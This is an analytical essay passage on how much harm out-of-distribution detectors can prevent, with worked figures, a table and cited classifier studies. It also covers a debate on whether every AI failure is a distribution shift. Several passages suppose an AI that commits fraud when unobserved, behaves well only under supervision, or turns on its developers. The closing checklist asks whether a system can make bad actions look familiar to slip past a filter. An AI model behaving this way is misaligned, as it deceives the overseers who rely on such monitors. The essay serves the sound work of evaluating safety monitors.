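Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs. Of these, 9,500 are familiar and lead to harm 0.4% of the time, which makes 38 harms. The other 500 are unfamiliar and lead to harm 4% of the time, which makes 20. A perfect detector blocks all 500 unfamiliar inputs and nothing else. It prevents 20 of the 58 harms, so about two thirds remain, even though unfamiliar inputs were ten times as likely to lead to harm. The harm rate among the inputs that the system handles falls from 0.58% to 0.40%.

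In general, if a share $u$ of inputs is unfamiliar and these are $r$ times as likely to lead to harm, the filter removes this share of the harm:

$$\frac{ur}{ur + (1-u)}$$

When $u$ is 5%, the filter removes half of the harm only if unfamiliar inputs are 19 times as dangerous as familiar ones, and 90% only if they are 171 times as dangerous. The next table keeps the same 9,500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar inputs but varies the harm rates.

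| Harm rate, familiar | Harm rate, unfamiliar | Share of harm removed | Rate before filtering | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 34% | 0.58% | 0.40% |
| 0.04% | 4% | 84% | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| 0.4% | 40% | 84% | 2.38% | 0.40% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 3.82% | 4.00% |

The filter helps most when familiar inputs are almost harmless or unfamiliar ones are extremely dangerous. When the two are equally dangerous, it does no better than blocking inputs at random. When familiar inputs are more dangerous, as in the last row and with unguarded allocations, the filter raises the harm rate. The rate after filtering always equals the harm rate of familiar inputs, so improving the detector cannot lower it further.

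If an attacker who has found a way to cause harm every time sends 100 of the 9,500 familiar inputs, the total number of harms in the original example rises from 58 to about 158. The filter still prevents 20 of them, so the share it prevents falls to 13%.

Counting harms can also undervalue the filter, because some harms are more serious than others. If each harm from an unfamiliar input does 50 times as much damage as one from a familiar input, blocking the 20 harmful unfamiliar inputs prevents 96% of the damage. But the filter also blocks 480 harmless inputs, or 24 for each harm it prevents. If people handle the 500 blocked inputs and cause harm in 1% of them, those five harms offset five of the 20 that the filter prevented.

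Tests on real classifiers show the same limits. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known label of every image. They ran 54 tests with new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial attacks. In most tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The share missed depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. If a classifier is wrong about 6% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones, a perfect detector catches 94% of its errors when half the images are unfamiliar, but only 47% when one in twenty is.

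Real detectors can do much worse. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a network that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Their filter rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges. It removed about a fifth of the errors, but it also rejected 15% of the whole set even though the network had those images right. These figures imply an error rate of 21.5% among rejected images and 19.9% among accepted ones, so the filter was barely better than rejecting images at random.

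The filter rejected far more images when the researchers damaged them. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the filter removed every error by rejecting every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, however, the rejected images had a lower error rate (31%) than the full set (39%), so filtering slightly raised the error rate among the images it kept.

Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that compares the network's internal features with those from its correct detections. On the undamaged images, it removed as many errors as the filter did and rejected fewer than half as many good images. Under the heaviest noise, it caught only 6% of errors. Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitor and the filter together, although the combination still rejected too many good images for a safety-critical system.

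### Is every failure a distribution shift?

A defender of the familiarity argument might reply that the 38 harms left in the illustration must also have come from unfamiliar inputs. On this view, developers would not have released a system that caused harm in training, so any later harm must be due to something new. Plaut argues along these lines but allows for exceptions. Without the exceptions, the claim is true by definition.

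A version of this dispute followed Dewey's post *My understanding of the alignment problem*. Dewey warns of "high-level distribution shift", in which a model stays competent in new circumstances but behaves harmfully, for example by committing fraud once it can get away with it. A commenter named Richard asked whether this would make every catastrophe a distribution shift by definition, since the agent caused none in training. Richard compared it to explaining dangerous human behaviour by saying that people no longer live where they evolved. The danger comes from how people think, even though most dangerous behaviour does happen outside those places.

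In the illustration, the definition moves the 38 harms from the familiar column to the unfamiliar one, so the harm rate for familiar inputs is always zero. But the detector still lets all 38 through, because it has only the inputs and their scores to go on. Catching them would require advance knowledge of which inputs lead to harm, which the familiarity score was supposed to provide.

The definition also makes the argument impossible to test. The natural test is to look for errors on familiar inputs, and these are easy to find. One classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Anyone who holds that every error comes from an out-of-distribution input would have to say that these images lie outside the training distribution.

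Counting any difference from the training data as a shift would also save the claim, but it would make nearly every input out-of-distribution, including the harmless ones, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless. Guérin and colleagues cite a result that new images are almost never weighted averages of the training images, even when they come from the same collection. Richard made the same objection about the real world, where everything shifts all the time.

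Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. Guérin and colleagues treat adversarial images as a type of out-of-distribution input. Dario and colleagues, three of whom worked on the earlier paper, treat them as a source of errors within the distribution. Even someone who knew the distribution perfectly could not determine from it alone where its edge lies. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of its probability. For a standard bell curve, the excluded 5% could be the values more than about 2 standard deviations from the centre or those within 0.06 standard deviations of it.

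Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity of the term "out-of-distribution" lets people believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data and offer a template for stating which kind of shift a study covers.

There are good arguments for the broader usage. Plaut points out that no one can observe an agent's "true goal", but researchers can test whether its good behaviour in one situation carries over to another. If the worry is that an agent behaves well only under supervision, calling this a distribution shift directs attention to an experiment in which researchers vary the supervision and watch what the agent does.

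Dewey also answers the charge of circularity. In Dewey's account, a model that misbehaves in use has usually either behaved the same way in training, where people failed to recognise the harm, or met a situation too different from those in training. Only the second is a distribution shift, so the claim is not true by definition. The distinction matters in practice because overlooked harm calls for better evaluation and new situations call for broader training.

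Richard's hardest example is a model whose environment stays the same while training makes it more intelligent, until it realises that it could turn on its developers. Dewey replies that people would then either fail to recognise the new behaviour as harmful or fail to train the model in the situations where it appears. The reply fits the example into the two categories, but it does not show that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag anything.

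The strongest reason to keep the category is that it predicts when retraining will help. The essay *low stakes alignment* argues that if no single decision matters much, developers can keep training a system on the inputs it encounters. The system may behave badly for a while after a change, but it adapts, and the total harm stays small. For example, if a change causes 20 harms on the first day and retraining each night halves the daily number, the total never reaches 40. That may be acceptable for bad film recommendations, but not for a system that can kill someone on the first day. Retraining also needs a signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad, so more recordings of ordinary drivers would not teach a car to stop at stop signs.

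The claim that a distribution shift caused a harm is testable if whoever makes it names the change in advance and predicts that undoing it will remove the harm. In CoinRun, the agent succeeds again when the coin is put back beside the wall. But a car trained on drivers who rolled through stop signs would still roll through them on the same streets, so a distribution shift doesn't explain its failure.

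### Questions to ask of a familiarity argument

- *Measurement*: Which unfamiliar inputs did the developers test, and did they choose them before seeing the results? Does the score respond to the detail that decides whether an action is right, even if that detail covers only a few pixels?
- *Harmlessness*: How often do inputs that pass the test lead to harm, and who decided what counts as harm? Without the first number, nobody can say how much harm the filter leaves.
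- *Persistence*: After every action that passes, is there always another that passes, including a safe way to stop? Can the system make a bad action familiar by repeating it?
- *No selection*: Who benefits when an input or action passes, and how many attempts do they get? This includes the system's own training process, which may make millions.
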